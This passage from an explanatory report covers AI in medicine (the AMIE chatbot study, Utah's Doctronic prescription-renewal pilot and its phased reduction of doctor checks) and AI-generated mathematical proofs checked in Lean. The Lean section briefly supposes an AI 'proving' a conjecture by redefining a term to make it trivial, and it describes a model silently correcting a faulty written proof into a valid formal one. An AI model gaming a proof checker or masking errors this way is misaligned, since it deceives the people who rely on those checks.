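Brodeur and colleagues then tried AMIE on real patients at a large Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 people with urgent appointments chatted with AMIE from home, up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. They received $25, later raised to $50. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, without extra medical training.

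A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if there was a danger of harm, if the patient became very distressed, or if the patient asked to end it. No conversation had to be stopped. Supervisors did make smaller corrections, for example after AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still to come. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version of the study that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 reports one hallucination (a claim without basis) and clinical clarifications in five cases.

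A hundred conversations without a stop are encouraging, but they are too few to rule out a fairly common danger. If 3% of conversations called for a stop, 100 in a row without one would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97^100). The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a rate of 3% would mean more than 40 dangerous conversations in eight months. A physician was also on hand during each of the 100 conversations to correct mistakes before the patient acted on them.

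To check AMIE's diagnoses, three doctors who had not seen its suggestions read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. For 90% of the 98 patients (out of 100) who had kept their appointments, AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis or something very close to it. Its first three did so for 75%, and its first suggestion alone for 56%. A doctor reading the whole list would therefore find the answer on it 90% of the time. A system treating patients alone would have to act mostly on its first suggestion, which was wrong or not close enough for 43 of the 98.

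AMIE's suggestions might also have influenced the final diagnoses. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the record often held only the clinician's judgement, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE tended to score higher on these patients than on the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. Possible reasons are that its suggestions influenced the clinicians and that untested complaints are often simple ones that clear up by themselves.

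Brodeur and colleagues also asked experienced physicians to compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without telling them which was which. The researchers made the plans look alike and cut the lists of diagnoses to the same length. The raters guessed the origin correctly 59% of the time, not much better than chance. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6), or in how appropriate (p = 0.1) and safe (p = 1.0) the plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

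The lack of a significant difference in 98 patients does not prove that AMIE and the clinicians are equally good. The clinicians could examine the patient and open the medical record, while AMIE could do neither. But the clinicians could also read AMIE's work before the visit, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of it. AMIE's worse result on practicality is unsurprising, because whether a plan is practical depends on things like what the patient can afford and how soon the clinic can book a scan, and little of that comes up in a chat about symptoms.

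### Who was left out

The clinic's staff had already sent anyone needing emergency care elsewhere. Patients also had to be adults known to the practice who mainly spoke English, had one main complaint, and had an account on the clinic's website and a computer rather than just a phone. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health problems. Over half of the clinic's urgent visits are by people over 60, but only 39% of the study's patients said they were 50 or older.

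During the chat, two participants turned out to meet an exclusion criterion, one because of pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem. In both cases, the recorded reason for the appointment was not what the patient wanted to discuss. Screening by recorded reason would also miss such patients in ordinary use, when nobody is monitoring the chat.

The study had no control group of similar patients who saw a clinician without talking to AMIE first, so it cannot show whether AMIE made anyone healthier, prevented a missed diagnosis or shortened a visit. The clinicians' opinions only partly make up for this. They returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits and had read AMIE's report before 44 of them. Of those 44 reports, they found 33 helpful and thought 25 had changed, or probably changed, what they did. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one clinician considered the report somewhat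 harmful because the mention of lymphoma might have frightened the patient.

AMIE did not save labour in this study, because every chat took up a physician's time on top of the normal appointment. Some clinicians also found it inefficient to receive the transcript outside their preparation time, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. A clinic could change both practices. If supervisors checked transcripts afterwards, or monitored several chats at once, AMIE might take over much of the history-taking. The clinicians said their visits had already shifted from collecting information to verifying it, and they compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. Notes of that quality don't replace doctors, but a doctor who can skip most of the questioning can see more patients.

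### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Hospitals usually plan to give AI to doctors rather than replace them with it, on the assumption that the two will do better together than either would alone. The evidence for this varies by task. In colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the procedure. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a second randomised trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra growths in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later got cancer.

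Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians with access to it often gave a worse answer than it could have given them. Perhaps they did not ask the right question, or they saw the better answer and did not believe it.

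Doctors need to know when the model is right, which is hardest in the cases where they need help. Telling them to trust it more would not solve the problem. Sánchez also reviews a trial in which physicians trained in the use of AI still followed its advice when it was wrong. Colonoscopy software is easier to check because it points at a spot that the doctor can then inspect, whereas a suggested diagnosis of a rare disease may take days of tests to check.

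GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the models in the *Science* paper, so the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI may have grown since then. If it has, the doctor's review becomes harder to defend as a way of improving accuracy, and hospitals will feel more pressure to delegate diagnosis to AI. But the 92% comes from written cases, in which someone has already gathered and selected the relevant information. The trial does not show that GPT-4 would beat a doctor who has to get that information from a patient.

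### Patients without a doctor

Patients can also consult chatbots without seeing a doctor. Almost a quarter of the participants in the Boston study had used a chatbot for their own health before the study began. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots used outside the health system can underestimate how urgent a problem is and handle mental health unreliably. Patients can't always tell good medical advice from bad, so they may miss these errors.

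The main tests of diagnostic AI leave out two problems that a patient alone with a chatbot faces. The patient must decide which facts to mention, whereas the gatekeeper in Microsoft's test already has all of them, including the results of any examination. The patient must also decide what to do with the answer. A list of seven diseases with the right one in third place may help a doctor who can test for it, but it could send a frightened person to the emergency department needlessly or reassure someone who ought to go.

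Companies that offer medical chatbots have mostly kept clinicians involved. Doctors at the French company Alan rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's systems do only low-risk, non-diagnostic work and can transfer patients to a nurse. An older symptom checker from Babylon Health worked on its own and drew criticism over possible misdiagnoses. Arrangements like Alan's give patients some protection, but they limit the number of conversations to what the available clinicians can check, which is the bottleneck the chatbot was meant to relieve.

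### Loss of skill

Clinicians can check an AI's work only if they could have done it alone, and people tend to lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence of this loss again comes from colonoscopy. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced detection software, and in 22.4% after the software had become routine.

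The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas to find, for example, or the doctors might have been busier. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The study also measured detection only with the software off. If AI adds 9 to 14 points to the detection rate, as in the two randomised trials, patients could be better off overall even if doctors' unaided rate fell by six points. They would be worse off when the system failed, or if they went to a clinic that did not have it. Doctors who train with the software always on may never learn to find adenomas unaided, and a before-and-after study of practising doctors cannot detect that.

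Colonoscopy depends on watching a screen closely, and the skill of reasoning through a difficult diagnosis may fade faster or more slowly than that when doctors work with AI. Randomised trials could measure this by having some doctors use AI for a year and then testing all the participants without it. Health systems have a reason to run these trials soon, because once nearly every doctor uses AI there will be no comparison group.

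Doctors may also fail to notice that a system has stopped working well. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that its area under the curve was 0.63. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it rated the first as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The staff who used the program every day had not noticed the problem.

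## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In the mammography trials and the AMIE study, a clinician still decided what happened to the patient. Utah plans to let software decide alone whether to renew a prescription. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to request renewals from an AI system made by the company Doctronic. Doctors check each renewal for now, but under the plan the system would later send renewals straight to the pharmacy. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called Doctronic the first AI "to legally prescribe routine refills". The department estimates that renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity.

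### The rules Utah set aside

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. The agency that regulates the industry, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the waiver.

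The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals for Utah residents for 12 months. All parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft". The Division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on them, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, and federal law still applies. The Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

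Every renewal still carries a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a physician approves each one, either directly or through a protocol that the AI follows. When a doctor has approved only the protocol, the doctor nominally authorizes each renewal, but the software makes the actual decision. The Office also says that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with an agreement not to enforce some of them.

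### Which medicines the AI can renew

The agreement lists about 190 drugs. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and some that people can buy without a prescription, such as ibuprofen and vitamin D. The list also has riskier drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

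The list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But the memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes that the AI renew blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone only for patients with recent blood tests, and that Doctronic drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The Office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

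### From login to pharmacy

A patient opens a free account, verifies their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

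The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and any laboratory tests that are due, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and they must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

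The AI's main handicap is the lack of the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys have got worse since. The Office concedes in its memo that this information matters most in chronic illness, which is the use it approved. It argues that ordinary renewals are often made with no more information. Doctors approve many from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's permission.

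This is a reasonable defence of the AI when compared with ordinary practice, but it does little to justify that practice. The pharmacist also has some advantages over the AI, including talking to the patient face to face and perhaps remembering them. The Office decided not to require access to records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both.

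### When doctors stop checking

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the tablets. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The Office later changed the first threshold to 250 renewals in each group of medicines, and it must approve each group's move to the next phase. Under the original rule, a run of easy renewals for vitamins and blood pressure tablets could have ended advance checks on blood thinners. But 250 renewals, like AMIE's 100 conversations, are too few to rule out rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, 250 renewals would include no such case about 78% of the time (0.999^250).

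Doctors were still checking every renewal about seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In late November 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the new thresholds on its website but listed no group that had passed one. It also gave October 2026 as the end of the pilot's first term and announced no extension there. On this evidence, Doctronic's AI had not yet renewed any class of medicine without a doctor's prior approval.

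### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| | More information was needed | 65 |
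| Referred the patient to a doctor (280) | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| | Referral was overcautious | 87 |

Without review, all 720 recommended renewals would have gone to the pharmacy, including the 65 for which the doctor wanted more information. Some of those 65 may still have been correct, since a missing laboratory result might have been normal. A second doctor also reviewed the doubtful cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations, so neither approved about 22 of the 720.

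The AI is much better than a doctor who approves every request without reading it. If doctors would have renewed the 87 prescriptions that the AI referred too cautiously, then 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a closer look. Such a doctor would have let all 258 through, while the AI referred 193 of them and let 65 through.

Once advance review ended, doctors would handle 280 requests instead of 1,000. If every request took equally long, each doctor could serve 3.6 times as many patients, but the referred cases probably take longer than average, so the real gain would be smaller. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would avoid some of the 87 unnecessary referrals, but the system might also approve some of the 193 requests that doctors thought it was right to refer.

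The results measure whether doctors agreed with the AI, and are little evidence of whether patients were harmed. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the AI did not ask, the AI and the doctor could both approve a blood thinner that was dangerous for that patient. The sample was also small, and the trial had no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way.

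After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst in the cases where its AI disagreed with doctors. This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor was checking every renewal at the time, and a patient who fainted at home might not connect it with a renewal or report it to the state. The Office has left most measurements of benefit to later phases and begun an independent evaluation.

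Whether 91% agreement is good enough depends on how often doctors agree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. Utah requires more of Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot and needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds, as would the 97% it reaches when either doctor's approval counts as agreement. Doctronic's own agreement with the state lists matching physicians' decisions as a benchmark but sets no required rate.

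Doctronic had given regulators a higher figure from its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but the lower one comes from prescription renewals, the work the AI is now doing.

Supporters argue that delay is dangerous too. The Office cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he counts being unable to afford the drug as part of that difficulty. Taken at face value, that would be about 37,500 deaths a year, and faster renewals could prevent only some of them.

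### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. They said patients who renew without this review can stay on outdated treatment for years.

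The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said a doctor was still checking every renewal and medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that writing the letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

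The first reply is sound, but it covers only the phase before renewals become automatic, and the complaint was about automatic renewals. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that the state's message had essentially been "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, carried by ABC News in July 2026). The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals, but it still has no veto.

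National organisations took up the board's concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewal is not a low-risk administrative task, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### Who pays for a mistake

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, examined the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She thought the contract was unclear about how accountable Doctronic would be if the AI's errors injured patients. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but that right is worth little if the company has disclaimed responsibility.

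According to the Office's memo, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting AI renewals from the other two provisions. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued.

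The Office now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient gets paid, but the patient may still have to prove that the renewal caused the injury and that a competent prescriber would have refused it. Courts have long judged what a competent doctor would do, but they have very little experience judging an AI.

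### Widening scope

Mello also worried about scope creep, in which a vendor greatly changes a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement leaves some room for this, because the Office's director can amend Doctronic's procedures in writing after consulting the Division. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, and Oskowitz imagines AI ordering tests and interpreting results so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients.

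Utah has also approved pilots at other companies. August AI and Legion Health renew prescriptions, as Doctronic does, but Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and recommend creams for it. In the first stage of Nolla's pilot, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. By the time of the slides, the Office had about 40 more proposals to evaluate. Each approved company gets its own agreement and safeguards, so the change is not quite as unexamined as Mello warned. But in about a year, Utah went from approving AI to renew existing prescriptions to approving it to start new ones, before it had shown that AI renewals were safe without advance review.

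### A licence for software

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants a licensing system with common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practise, like the training and tests doctors go through. Utah's slides list licensing as one of several long-term possibilities. Under that option, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the Division would handle enforcement afterwards.

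A licence would be better than separate deals with each company, but it would work differently for software than for people. A doctor's abilities change slowly after the final exam, while a company can replace its model overnight for every patient, so regulators would have to repeat the tests after major updates. Discipline would also be harder, because suspending a doctor affects one practice, while suspending a widely used AI could leave a whole state's patients without their usual way to get medicine. Regulators might hesitate to suspend it even with good reason, and would then have less control in practice than the law gave them.

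### Federal law and other states

States license doctors, but the FDA regulates medical devices, including software that directly affects care, and Utah cannot waive federal law for Doctronic. The company regards its AI as practising medicine under state law, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think they need it. The FDA responded that it had not authorised any AI chatbot but intended to take a restrained approach, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised the Associated Press report. That approach is softer than the agency's traditional role would suggest, but it does not amount to approval, and later FDA leaders could be stricter.

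In most of the country, existing limits on who may prescribe already rule out similar AI renewals. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have programmes for waiving rules. Wyoming has joined them. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have gone further and introduced bills to license medical AI services. Many such bills follow a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale.

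Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. Doctronic's first waiver was for one year and covered only state rules. The federal government is also funding a health research programme to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease.

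## Mathematics after AI began proving new results

If human-level abstract reasoning displaces people anywhere, it should do so early in mathematics. Mathematicians run few experiments, have no patients to wait for, and need no permission to prove a theorem. In medicine, Doctronic could not renew prescriptions until Utah set aside its licensing rules.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős's problems had missed. Six months later, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that mathematicians were using AI to prove new results in a day instead of the weeks or months they would once have needed.

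Test scores rose just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. The errors may have lowered the earlier score, but they can't explain most of the rise.

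FrontierMath problems have known answers, but Epoch also tested models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open. The models solved two within Epoch's fixed budget. Across all attempts, which used more than $220,000 of computing, they reportedly solved five, at an average of at least $44,000 each. A model can evidently answer nearly every hard question in a test and still fail on most open problems.

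### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof once experts have read it, which works badly for very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organised a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

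A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code. A large outer layer of Lean expands the shortcuts in the code and translates it into a very simple logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation one step at a time. If a step has a wrong sign or skips a case, Lean rejects the proof.

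Writing the Lean code used to be the part that took the most work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing its proof in Lean. Claude formalised it in 11 days with 13 million lines of code, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that a few months earlier Buzzard had laughed when someone asked whether AI would help.

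Once a proof is written as code, checking it takes very little time. One checker took 28 minutes to check a proof of 17 million lines. An AI can therefore try many approaches, because the checker rejects the wrong ones before anyone has to read them.

Lean itself can have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits found one that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear valid, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and Lean's developers have since patched it. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

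### Proving the right statement

Lean checks a proof only against the statement in the code, which may differ from what people think it says. An AI could "prove" a famous conjecture by redefining one of its terms to make the statement trivial.

Checking that a Lean proof proves the intended theorem is easier for some theorems than for others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. The hypothesis's one-line statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge had not written it himself. The organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

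On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another famous problem. Five physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

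### When the code and the paper differ

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked for a Lean version. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The faulty proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Someone told only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the written proof was valid too.

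OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to whoever settles whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that such a fluid does not always stay smooth. About 10,000 AI agents had described a vortex that tightens and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the search took 88 hours and the Lean version another 17.

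De Moura says that members of the Lean community ran the code through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. But when Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with OpenAI's paper, they found different arguments. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Both arguments sum terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. In the Lean proof, they shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires one more derivative.

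Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The mismatch still matters because mathematicians build on a paper's lemmas as well as its main theorem, and Lean has not checked these lemmas as written.

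OpenAI's vortex also needs an outside force to push the fluid. Clay's problem statement allows this, and the institute said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled". In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed the same result with no outside force. One step in their 79-page paper relies on numerical data they have not released, so nobody can fully check it yet.

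### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so there were roughly nine families per 100 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

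About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true share with errors could be much higher, since one day is too short to check them all.

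The formal proofs need outside checks too. On 12 November, Buzzard noted that many of the October results had not yet been tested for altered theorems and exploited bugs (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Riemann proof passed those tests within a day, which suggests they are easy to run when enough people care about the result.

### What happens to referees

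Mathematicians are normally slow to accept a major proof, and Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. That minimum wait is more than 160 times the 105 hours that OpenAI's agents needed for the search and the Lean version together. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize money for the Riemann hypothesis.

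Machines already do some of the referee's work. De Moura says that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tells people who write to him claiming a proof to check it in Lean first. AI can also find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres writes, Vakil reported that several people had found problems with the help of AI models. A problem found this way may not be fatal, but human referees then know where to look.

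Checking a proof in Lean or quickly searching it for errors doesn't establish whether the result is new, credits earlier work, or was worth proving. OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, under its own rules for revisions, so no journal had checked them for these things first. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that people can hardly read.

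### Who chooses the problems

People still choose most of the problems, but increasingly those people work at AI companies. OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The two had in fact been working on different equations. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used their unpublished drafts, which they had kept in its coding tool, and OpenAI denied doing so.

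Willison (2026) quotes Tao's response that even a rumour can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the people working on it have finished. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. If they stop, the human side of the field could slow down even as the number of theorems grows.

In the Riemann work, Alpöge pointed Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. He could not judge every step himself, so he relied on Lean to check them. Choosing problems may not stay a human job either. By April, Quanta Magazine was describing cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little human involvement.

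### Displacement or different work

The case that AI is displacing mathematicians rests on what it has already done. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI supplied skilled labour for an existing plan. Most research mathematicians spend much of their time on such labour. De Moura says some colleagues fear becoming obsolete and others are grieving.

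The opposing view is that mathematics aims at more than proving theorems. People who work on a problem also record where they got stuck, cite the ideas they used and learn from what failed. Tao warns in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* that AI can now produce the proof without any of this. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat formalisation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof to take years. OpenAI has also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Its models wrote the Lean version in a day, yet three specialists will lead a review and OpenAI will pay for a conference about it, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026).

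AI-generated proofs currently need plenty of explaining, but this is weak protection for mathematicians' jobs. A model that can find a proof may soon be able to explain it too, and OpenAI says it wants to improve the exposition in future releases. The jobs would also depend on universities and governments paying people to understand theorems that machines have already proved.

These results could not yet have affected employment much, because most date from the second half of 2026 and universities plan posts and doctoral places years ahead. Many mathematicians are also paid partly to teach. Doctoral students look more exposed. A supervisor usually gives a student an open problem that seems solvable within a few years. If a model can solve it in three hours, working on it still trains the student, but it no longer leads to a publication or helps much in getting a job.

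Mathematics may be a poor guide to other professions, because few have anything like the proof checker Lean to separate right answers from wrong ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

So far, the power mathematicians have lost has gone to companies. OpenAI decides which problems its unreleased model attempts and which proofs others may see. An advisory group of mathematicians urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI consulted the group about the October release and published estimates of the computing used, but did not name the model or publish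 the prompts.

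## AI in laboratory science and drug development

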